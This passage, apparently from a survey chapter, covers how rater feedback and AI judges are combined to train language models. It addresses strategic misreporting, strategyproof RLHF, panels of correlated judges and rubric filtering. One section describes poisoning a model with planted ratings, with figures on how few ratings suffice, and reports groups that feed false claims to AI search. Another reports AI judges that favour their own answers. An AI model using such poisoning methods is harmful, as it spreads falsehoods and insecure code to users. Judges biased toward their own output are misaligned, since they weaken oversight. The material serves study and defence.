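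The machine also doesn't check facts, and its participants exchange opinions only through the statements it writes. If all five start with the same false belief, the most acceptable statement will probably repeat it. A human mediator could bring in an expert, and members who spoke directly might discover that one of them knew more about the subject. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, thought of deliberation as people giving one another reasons. A reward model that predicts endorsement can find wording that five people will accept, but it doesn't evaluate their reasons.

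## Teachers who answer strategically or plant feedback

A member of a group using the Habermas Machine could overstate an objection so that the next draft moves closer to their view. Any teacher who knows how a developer combines answers could do something similar. Repeating questions won't expose them, because someone who lies with a clear aim can give the same answer every time.

### Why exaggeration pays

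Suppose five teachers rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the mean and the median are both 5. If the teacher who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.4, which that teacher prefers, but the median stays at 5.

The others can exaggerate too. If everyone pulls the mean as far towards their own wish as the scale allows, they report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean is back at 5, but four of the five reports are false and make a mild disagreement look severe.

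No teacher can gain this way when the result is the median. The teacher who wants 8 is already above the median of 5, so any report over 5 leaves it unchanged, and a report under 5 would lower it. This holds whenever teachers prefer results closer to their own ideal.

Teachers who compare responses can't exaggerate scores, but they can still lie about which response they prefer. In the earlier example, 60% of teachers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins the Borda count by 0.7 to 0.6. If the majority all claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.4 and A wins. A would also win if only slightly more than a third of them lied. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always choose the response that a majority prefers to each of the others, when there is one. Here such a rule would choose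 A from the honest votes, so nobody would have a reason to lie.

However, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit in the 1970s on rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one person always gets their favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. With only two options, nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

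*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to a robot that watches several people act, infers what each wants, and tries to maximize their total satisfaction. If people care much more about the robot's later actions than about their own demonstrations, the only deterministic methods safe from manipulation are those that let a single person decide and those that limit the robot to two courses of action. In a small simulation with two people, one did best by being honest when the other wanted similar things, and by misleading the robot when the other wanted something different.

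Lying is less attractive if the teacher has to give something up to do it. Suppose a woman values three meals at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If she cooks her favourite, the robot will later serve everyone the third meal, and if she cooks the second, it will serve the second. Let α be the weight she puts on the meal she cooks herself. Honestly cooking her favourite earns her 0.5α + 0.1(1 − α) and lying by cooking the second earns her 0.4, so lying pays only if α is below 0.75. In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) built on this idea to make honesty the best strategy without making one person a dictator or limiting the choice to two options. But a teacher who lies when rating a chatbot's answers gives up almost nothing, so this protection mostly disappears.

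### Training that teachers can't game

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied the same problem for RLHF. In their model, each of k teachers judges n fixed pairs of responses. Responses have d measurable features, such as detail and warmth, and each teacher's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of its features. Teachers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, but a strategic teacher can answer as if their weights were different. The developer wants to maximize the teachers' average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no teacher can expect to gain by using false weights, whatever the others do.

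Methods that estimate each teacher's reward and then combine the estimates fail this test. In this example, one teacher cares only about detail and the other only about warmth:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| True value to the first teacher | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second teacher | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Value the first teacher pretends to get | 0 | 0.75 |
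| Average the developer sees | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The first teacher doesn't mind warmth but pretends to dislike it, and so gets B instead of A. The same lie also works under MaxMin-RLHF, which helps the worst-off group, because it makes the first teacher look badly off under A.

One strategic teacher can eliminate almost all of the achievable satisfaction. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, every teacher but one likes A and gets nothing from B. The remaining teacher prefers B only slightly, but pretends to care strongly about a feature of B that nobody cares about, so the method picks B.

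A feigned preference works only if it is as strong as all the real ones combined. If 99 teachers each pick A 51% of the time, one teacher would have to pick B more than about 98% of the time to outweigh them. Pooled training would count that teacher's answers as one vote in a hundred. A developer could also prevent the manipulation by scaling every teacher's weights to the same overall strength, but that would reduce the influence of a teacher whose strong preference was real.

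Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one where no teacher can gain by answering dishonestly) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of teachers. The proof treats each response as a candidate in an election, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the method must either follow one teacher's preferences or choose between two fixed responses. Suppose it follows the first of five teachers, who values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at almost 0 and B at 1. It picks A, for an average of about 0.2, when B would have given almost 1. A method limited to two fixed responses does badly when every teacher strongly prefers a third. Letting the method choose at random doesn't raise this limit.

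Their own algorithm, called the pessimistic median, avoids this limit by adding an assumption. It works like this:

1. Estimate each teacher's feature weights from that teacher's answers alone.
2. Find the range of weights that fit those answers reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across teachers. Because each weight has a range, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest satisfaction it could have under that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

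The added assumption is that a policy can set every feature independently, so any amount of detail can go with any amount of warmth. With plenty of data, the best policy then turns a feature all the way up if its median weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so teachers gain nothing by exaggerating. The two-response example violates the assumption, because getting more detail there means giving up all the warmth.

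With limited data, a teacher can gain at most an amount proportional to κ√(d/n) by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves this limit. The coefficient κ is smaller when the teacher's comparisons cover everything a policy might do. A teacher still has some incentive to lie because the algorithm might get the sign of a weak preference wrong, and exaggerating can prevent that.

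The loss in average satisfaction is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again leaving out constants and coverage. With ten times as many teachers, each teacher would have to judge a hundred times as many pairs to keep the second term the same. That might be practical for a council of a dozen people, but not for the millions who use a chatbot.

The first term is too optimistic. Its proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average as more teachers join, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of teachers like warmth slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% dislike it strongly, with a weight of −1. The median stays at about 0.1 and the average at about −0.34, however many teachers there are. The algorithm would make the model as warm as possible, although the group as a whole would be better off with a cold one.

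Ordinary pooled training can do better than these results suggest. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that when teachers answer without random mistakes, their choices show which side they take but not how strongly, so they can't exaggerate. Pooled training is then strategyproof, under the same conditions that give each teacher a proportional say. The Borda trick fails here because every question has only two answers, but it works again when a developer optimizes hard for the single best of many responses.

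Even then, the result can badly hurt a small group that cares intensely about something the majority barely minds. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where that pattern didn't arise. Still, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse than under a model that chose at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum removes such harm but lowers the average outcome somewhat. It also rewards people who pretend to be badly off, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

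Developers can also pay people for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, a family of payment schemes that can reward honest opinions without an answer key. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts the weight given to each worker's feedback over time so that honesty brings more long-term influence or pay. Payments suit contractors who want the money, but someone who wants a chatbot to recommend their product would willingly give up the pay.

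### Planted ratings

A more hostile teacher may want a model to tell everybody something false. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user could do this with only the ability to write prompts and rate the answers. They mixed planted ratings with ordinary ones, trained a model on them, and tested it with questions that offered a planted answer and a sound one. The percentages show how often the model found the planted answer more probable:

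| Planted content | Planted ratings | Ordinary ratings | Without planted ratings | With planted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| An insecure coding habit | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0% to 3% | 53% |

For the financial news, 250 planted ratings were enough to reach about 75%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred ratings can also make a model produce insecure code, but the experiment they report used about 2,000.

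The ordinary ratings did not concern the planted claims, so no honest user contradicted them, which is realistic for an obscure subject. On a popular subject, thousands of other people might rate the same kind of answer and outweigh the planter. Planted ratings also made up at least 9% of the data in every row of the table, a far larger share than one person could easily reach on a major chatbot.

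The experiments covered one 7-billion-parameter model and one training method. A model can also assign a higher probability to a false statement than to a true one without producing it unprompted, so the effect on ordinary conversations may be smaller. Hilel and colleagues tested no defences. They urge caution about training on unfiltered ratings but acknowledge that companies may already have filters that would stop such an attack.

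People are already trying to manipulate deployed systems by planting text. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that companies selling peptides spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence the two systems' answers. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false information to AI models. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. These cases don't involve ratings, but they show that people have the motive and patience to manipulate AI systems. A search tool can stop repeating a false page once the page disappears, whereas a claim learned from ratings stays in the model until somebody retrains it.

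Honest ratings can also distort a model, as the GPT-4o episode suggests. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who tend to choose the chatbot closest to their politics and then rate its answers honestly. Each model moves towards the average of its own users' feedback, which can attract more users with similar politics. A developer looking for manipulation might struggle to distinguish an honest but one-sided audience from an organized campaign.

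### What the defences do to honest minorities

Small groups of honest users can be just as hard to tell from planters. Suppose 20 people with a rare illness each leave 10 ratings against a misleading answer about its treatment, and a planter leaves 300 in favour of it. Nobody else rates that answer. The outcome depends on the defence:

| Defence | Honest ratings | Planted ratings | Planted share |
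|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | 60% |
| Five ratings per account | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| The same limit, but the planter opens 60 accounts | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| The same limit with identity checks, which 15 patients refuse | 25 | 5 | 17% |

A limit on each account works well against someone who plants feedback from one account, but makes things worse if that person can open more accounts. It also halves the patients' influence. The same limit would restrict the few speakers of a small language who rate hundreds of answers because nobody else can.

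Identity checks make it harder for one person to open several accounts, but the people most at risk from being identified may refuse them. Someone asking about an abortion or a banned religion, for example, has good reason to stay anonymous. The checks also don't stop a campaign of real people who each use their own account.

Taking the median across accounts would protect the patients against one account that plants feedback, but not against 60 fake ones. Signed trust would fail more badly against the 60, because it needs reliable teachers to outnumber opposed ones and would start counting the patients' ratings in reverse. Even when medians work, they can leave any honest group smaller than half without influence, however much its members care, and this would happen to the 40% who strongly dislike warmth.

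Filters that remove unusual teachers have a similar effect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers differ greatly in how they select and check teachers, and often don't explain why. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out inconsistent teachers changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though the simulation in its appendix suggests a lower figure.

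*Users as Annotators* proposes a more targeted filter. It shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better one. This should catch people who click at random. But someone planting feedback could rate honestly on every subject except one and still receive a high weight. Users who sincerely dislike the "better" model's style would also lose influence.

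The most thorough defence is to keep users' ratings out of training and rely on hired teachers, but this loses information that only users have. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that answers written with access to a user's feedback resolved more of the user's problems than answers written without it, yet an AI judge preferred the answers written without it. An AI judge therefore can't simply replace the missing ratings. Hired teachers can't always replace them either, since a small team can easily include nobody from a minority group.

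Developers could instead use ratings to decide which answers need attention, and have vetted people judge those answers before any training. The 20 patients could then bring the misleading answer to a specialist's attention without outvoting anyone. This would be slow, and the specialist might be wrong, but anyone planting feedback would have to convince someone who can check the claim.

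## AI models as teachers and panels of AI judges

An AI model can supply the hundreds of thousands of judgements that training often uses, which is more than specialists can produce by checking disputed answers one at a time. A developer gives the model a prompt, one or two responses and written instructions for judging them, then trains another model on the resulting judgements. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

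The judge's instructions are usually a constitution or a rubric. A constitution is a list of general principles for all conversations, such as preferring the less discriminatory response. Anthropic introduced the idea in 2022, and Collective Constitutional AI later drew its principles from public votes. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the response advises calling an ambulance. The judge passes or fails the response on each criterion, and the weighted share of passes becomes the reward.

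*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a single Llama model to rate both responses in about 70,000 pairs under ten safety rules, which comes to roughly 1.4 million ratings. GPT-4 also helped choose the ten rules from a pool of 100. A quirk of the Llama model could affect every rating, whereas one person's quirks mostly averaged out among InstructGPT's 40 contractors.

### Leanings from earlier training

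An AI teacher has biases from its own training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured these biases in ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used psychologists' word lists to compare the scores of words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

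Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words, such as freedom, higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words, such as love, higher. Both groups scored love highly, but only the Llama group put freedom near it. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

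The original language models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between a Llama model's log-probabilities and a Gemma model's as a reward, much as DPO does. Under this reward, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes they tried.

To see whether training on human preferences would remove the difference, the researchers trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data with identical settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a similar gap remained between them and a model built on Qwen. The leanings may last so long because few ordinary comparisons involve love or freedom.

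One-word answers are a narrow test, and the results are reward scores rather than the behaviour of a policy trained on those scores. Still, a judge that works only from written principles has no new human comparisons to correct its biases, and a principle such as "choose the wiser answer" is so vague that those biases can easily affect its choices.

### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design and test its limits in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction,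 yet it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists per dataset and found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had. But it depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that opens a conversation. This table shows how often a Qwen student's answers mentioned wolves after it learned from a wolf-loving teacher:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
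|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50% | 13% | 20% |
| None | 2% | 16% | 19% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1% | 13% | 96% |

In each column, the student trained with that column's prompt has the highest figure, and the other two students' figures are close together. The trait therefore hardly appears when the prompt differs from the one used in training.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. These students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set. The effect was weak when that set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA may not explain every case.

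In these experiments the student copies text that the teacher wrote. A judge that only picks A or B passes on far less information per example, so the results give more reason for concern about training on a model's writing than on its verdicts.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may prefer its own answer to another model's because that answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. On a set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken this effect. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, when you would expect an increase, so hiding the names offers little protection.

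*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier research that linked a model's bias toward its own text to how well it recognizes that text. Shared mistakes are another likely cause. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses the 20 that the judge misses. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of those 20, the judge gives it 72 points instead of 60. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. It loses 10 points on the questions that only it got right. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 6 of the 10 questions both miss, it gains 6 points, for a total of 86.

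In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges on Helm, a public leaderboard that uses multiple-choice questions, overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was sometimes much greater when the same company had made both the judge and the model. A developer who trains a strong model on a weaker judge's verdicts would therefore sometimes penalize it for correct answers.

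### How many votes a panel has

One possible remedy is a panel of different models. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each judge is right more than half the time on a two-way question, and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows. Dawid–Skene makes the same independence assumption about human teachers. With nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% of the time if they all made identical mistakes.

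The effective number of votes measures how far a panel falls short of independence. Record each judge's error as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and suppose these records all have variance v. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the average error of n judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For independent judges it would be v / n. The panel therefore varies as much as this many independent judges:

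n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.5, nine judges count as 9 / 5 = 1.8. Adding more helps very little, because n_eff can never exceed 1 / r:

| Correlation r | Nine judges count as | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two tasks asked whether one sentence follows from another, a third asked which of two hypotheses best explains a situation, and the last asked which of two responses is better. The final column gives the accuracy Kohli predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates:

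| Task | r | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Hypotheses | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Responses | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

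A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best, so the panel may still be the safer choice. In the first three tasks, "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so several models might be marked wrong for sharing a defensible minority reading of an ambiguous sentence. That can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It had the fewest effective votes when comparing responses, a task with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the same annotations count as four to six votes.

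Across 71 models on Helm, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random choice is too low a baseline, because people and models both pick some wrong answers more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend when comparing models from different developers. This trend is more worrying than the 60% figure because, although better models make fewer mistakes, other models may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

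### Does it help to mix model families?

Choosing judges from different developers helps, but only to a limited extent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied labels for online shopping, found correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than every individual judge, unlike Kohli's panel, where judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

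A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee many fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models, using classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26,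 but the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. For example, if two judges both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and, when asked separately, that it is smaller, they must share an error. This check misses judges who both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. When the researchers used the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both judges accepted were false, and the check could certify at least 11% as errors.

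Reweighting the judges recovers little of the lost accuracy. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote on the first task (70.7% against 72.0%). Even weights based on the answer key barely helped, and no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli also describes CARE, a method that models what the judges have in common and reduced errors by up to 25%. If r fell from 0.39 to 0.20, nine judges would count as 3.5 votes, and Kohli expects this would close about half of the gap.

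### Asking the same judge again

A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. A developer can average several of them, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the benefit:

ρ_K = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Here φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, and ρ_K is the reliability of the average of K verdicts, meaning the share of its variance that reflects stable differences between responses. If φ is 0.3, five verdicts have a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68:

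| Verdicts | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

"Reliability" here means only that the judge would give similar averages again. A verdict can be modeled as the response's true quality plus a steady bias plus random noise. Averaging five verdicts divides the variance of the noise by five but leaves the bias unchanged, because it is the same in all five. If a judge always passes longer answers and fails shorter ones, φ is 1, and the formula gives it perfect reliability after a single verdict.

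The Spearman–Brown formula is closely related to the formula for effective votes, since ρ_K is φ times the effective number of K votes with correlation φ. But in the effective-votes formula, correlation between different judges' errors represents shared mistakes, whereas Spearman–Brown takes correlation between repeated verdicts to reflect real differences between responses. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which interpretation is right.

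*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to filter rubrics. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and a judge applies every criterion to each response five times. A statistical model then estimates the probability that ρ₅ is at least one half, or equivalently that φ is at least 1/6. If that probability is below 0.55, the method drops the criterion for that prompt, unless the criterion is heavily weighted or has too little evidence.

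Li and colleagues' ENCORE weights rules without repeating verdicts. It uses the entropy H of the ratings under each rule, which is higher when the ratings are more evenly spread:

w_k = e^(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j / τ)

With τ at its default of 2, a rule gets 1.65 times the weight of one whose entropy is higher by 1. Across the ten rules, those with higher entropy predicted people's choices less accurately (a correlation of −0.93). But if half of all responses break a rule and the judge detects every case, its verdicts are split as evenly as coin tosses. Repeated verdicts would distinguish this judge from one that guesses at random, which is the main advantage of RAR².

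Yin and colleagues compared RAR² with training on all criteria, averaging over five verdicts in both cases. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% with RAR² and 46.2% with all criteria. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.3% and 69.7%, respectively. Dropping the same share of criteria at random reduced the smaller model's score to 43.1%. A stricter threshold of 0.70 also did worse than keeping all criteria, because it removed useful ones.

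The judge that scored these tests also supplied the training rewards, so any bias it had could have raised the scores. A blind comparison by human experts is more convincing. The experts preferred the smaller model's answers after RAR² on 72 of 100 medical questions, against 9 for ordinary rubric training, and on 79 of 100 questions in finance and law, against 18.

RAR² also raised the judge's agreement with experts from 72% to 96% on finance and law, which is puzzling. With ordinary training, about 28% of verdicts were wrong. RAR² dropped about 15% of verdicts, so even if all of those had been wrong, about 13% should still have been wrong. Only about 2% were, although dropping a criterion doesn't change the other verdicts. The experts used different labels for the two methods, which may explain part of the difference.

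Yin and colleagues also showed that consistency and accuracy can conflict. When they removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length.

### Learning how to combine judges

Instead of judging reliability by repetition, a developer can fit the combination to examples of the preferences it should reproduce. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, gave ten judges one criterion each, such as truthfulness or clarity. They then trained a small model f to turn the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ into a prediction of the target score t:

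minimize Σ (f(s₁, …, s₁₀) − t)²

The best version of the learned combination explained 57.8% of the variation in the target scores. A plain average explained 49.8%, a simple linear fit 54.4%, and the best single judge 35.3%. The linear fit alone therefore gave more than half of the improvement over the average. The learned combination was also much less sensitive than the average to judges becoming too strict or too generous.

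However, the target scores came from a large Llama model playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. The result shows that one AI model's ratings can help predict another's, but not that the combined ratings would match people's. The fitted model also gave almost no weight to harmlessness. That may suit a dataset where few answers are dangerous, but it would be a poor basis for judging requests about weapons.

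### Weighting teachers word by word

Teachers can also supply more than verdicts. In distillation, a student writes a response and learns to match the probabilities a teacher gives to each possible next token. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, combine specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions, all trained from the same starting model. Their method, TrustMOPD, changes each teacher's weight as the response proceeds:

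w_k = (d_k / μ_k)^γ / Σ_j (d_j / μ_j)^γ

d_k measures how far teacher k's preferences for the next token differ from the starting model's, and μ_k is that teacher's usual difference. Dividing by μ_k keeps a teacher that training changed a lot from dominating everywhere. The exponent γ, normally 7, concentrates the weight on the teachers with the highest ratios d_k/μ_k. If one teacher's ratio is 1.5 and the other two have a ratio of 1, the first gets about 90% of the weight.

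The student started at an average score of 24.9, while using the right specialist for each test gave 30.5. Training with TrustMOPD raised the student's score to 30.0, closing 91.5% of the gap without subject labels. Equal weights closed 54.4%. When most training prompts combined two skills, TrustMOPD closed 98.0% of the gap, compared with 54.5% for the best alternative that used no subject labels.

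The weights are based on the assumption that a specialist differs most from its starting model where it has learned something useful. This worked for these teachers, whose tasks mostly had answers that a program could check. But d_k measures the size of a change, not whether it was an improvement. If training had taught a teacher to flatter users who ask about their own poems, the teacher would probably differ most in those conversations and get the most weight there. The method also requires teachers to have a common starting model, so they are more likely to have inherited the same biases.

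### Merging rankings and removing cycles

A judge that compares responses in pairs can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each problem in two benchmarks. Its choices contained such cycles for 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the mathematics problems.

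Their method, PGED, draws each judge's choices as a graph, with an arrow from the preferred response to the other. It adds up the judges' arrows, then removes the set R of arrows with the smallest total weight that leaves no cycles:

w(A → B) = Σ_i w_i(A → B)

R* = the R that minimizes the total weight of its arrows, with no cycles left

Suppose three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but two of them prefer C to A. Removing the arrow from C to A resolves the cycle by overruling only two votes, the fewest possible, and ranks the responses A, B, C. This is essentially the Kemeny rule from voting theory, which picks the ranking that overrules the fewest pairwise votes. Finding the exact solution can take too long when there are many responses, so PGED uses a faster approximation.

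Hu and colleagues had three small models choose among ten answers written by a much larger one, Qwen2-72B. Averaged over five benchmarks, the chosen answers scored 57.0% with PGED, 54.9% when the graphs were merged without removing cycles, and 53.7% with a majority vote. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, the chosen answers scored 53.1%, or 55.0% with cycles removed. Small judges can therefore help choose among a stronger model's answers.

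Hu and colleagues also prove that PGED finds the true order with high probability if enough judges make independent errors and each is right more than half the time on every pair. But for ten responses in a strict order and judges who are right 70% of the time, their bound guarantees a 95% chance of success only with about 375 independent judges. Three judges are far too few for this guarantee, so the evidence for PGED comes from its benchmark results rather than the theorem.

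Removing cycles also assumes that a true order exists, but a cycle among judges with different values may accurately reflect their disagreement. A bias may not create any cycles, either. If all three judges always preferred the longer response, their graphs would agree perfectly, and PGED would rank the responses by length.
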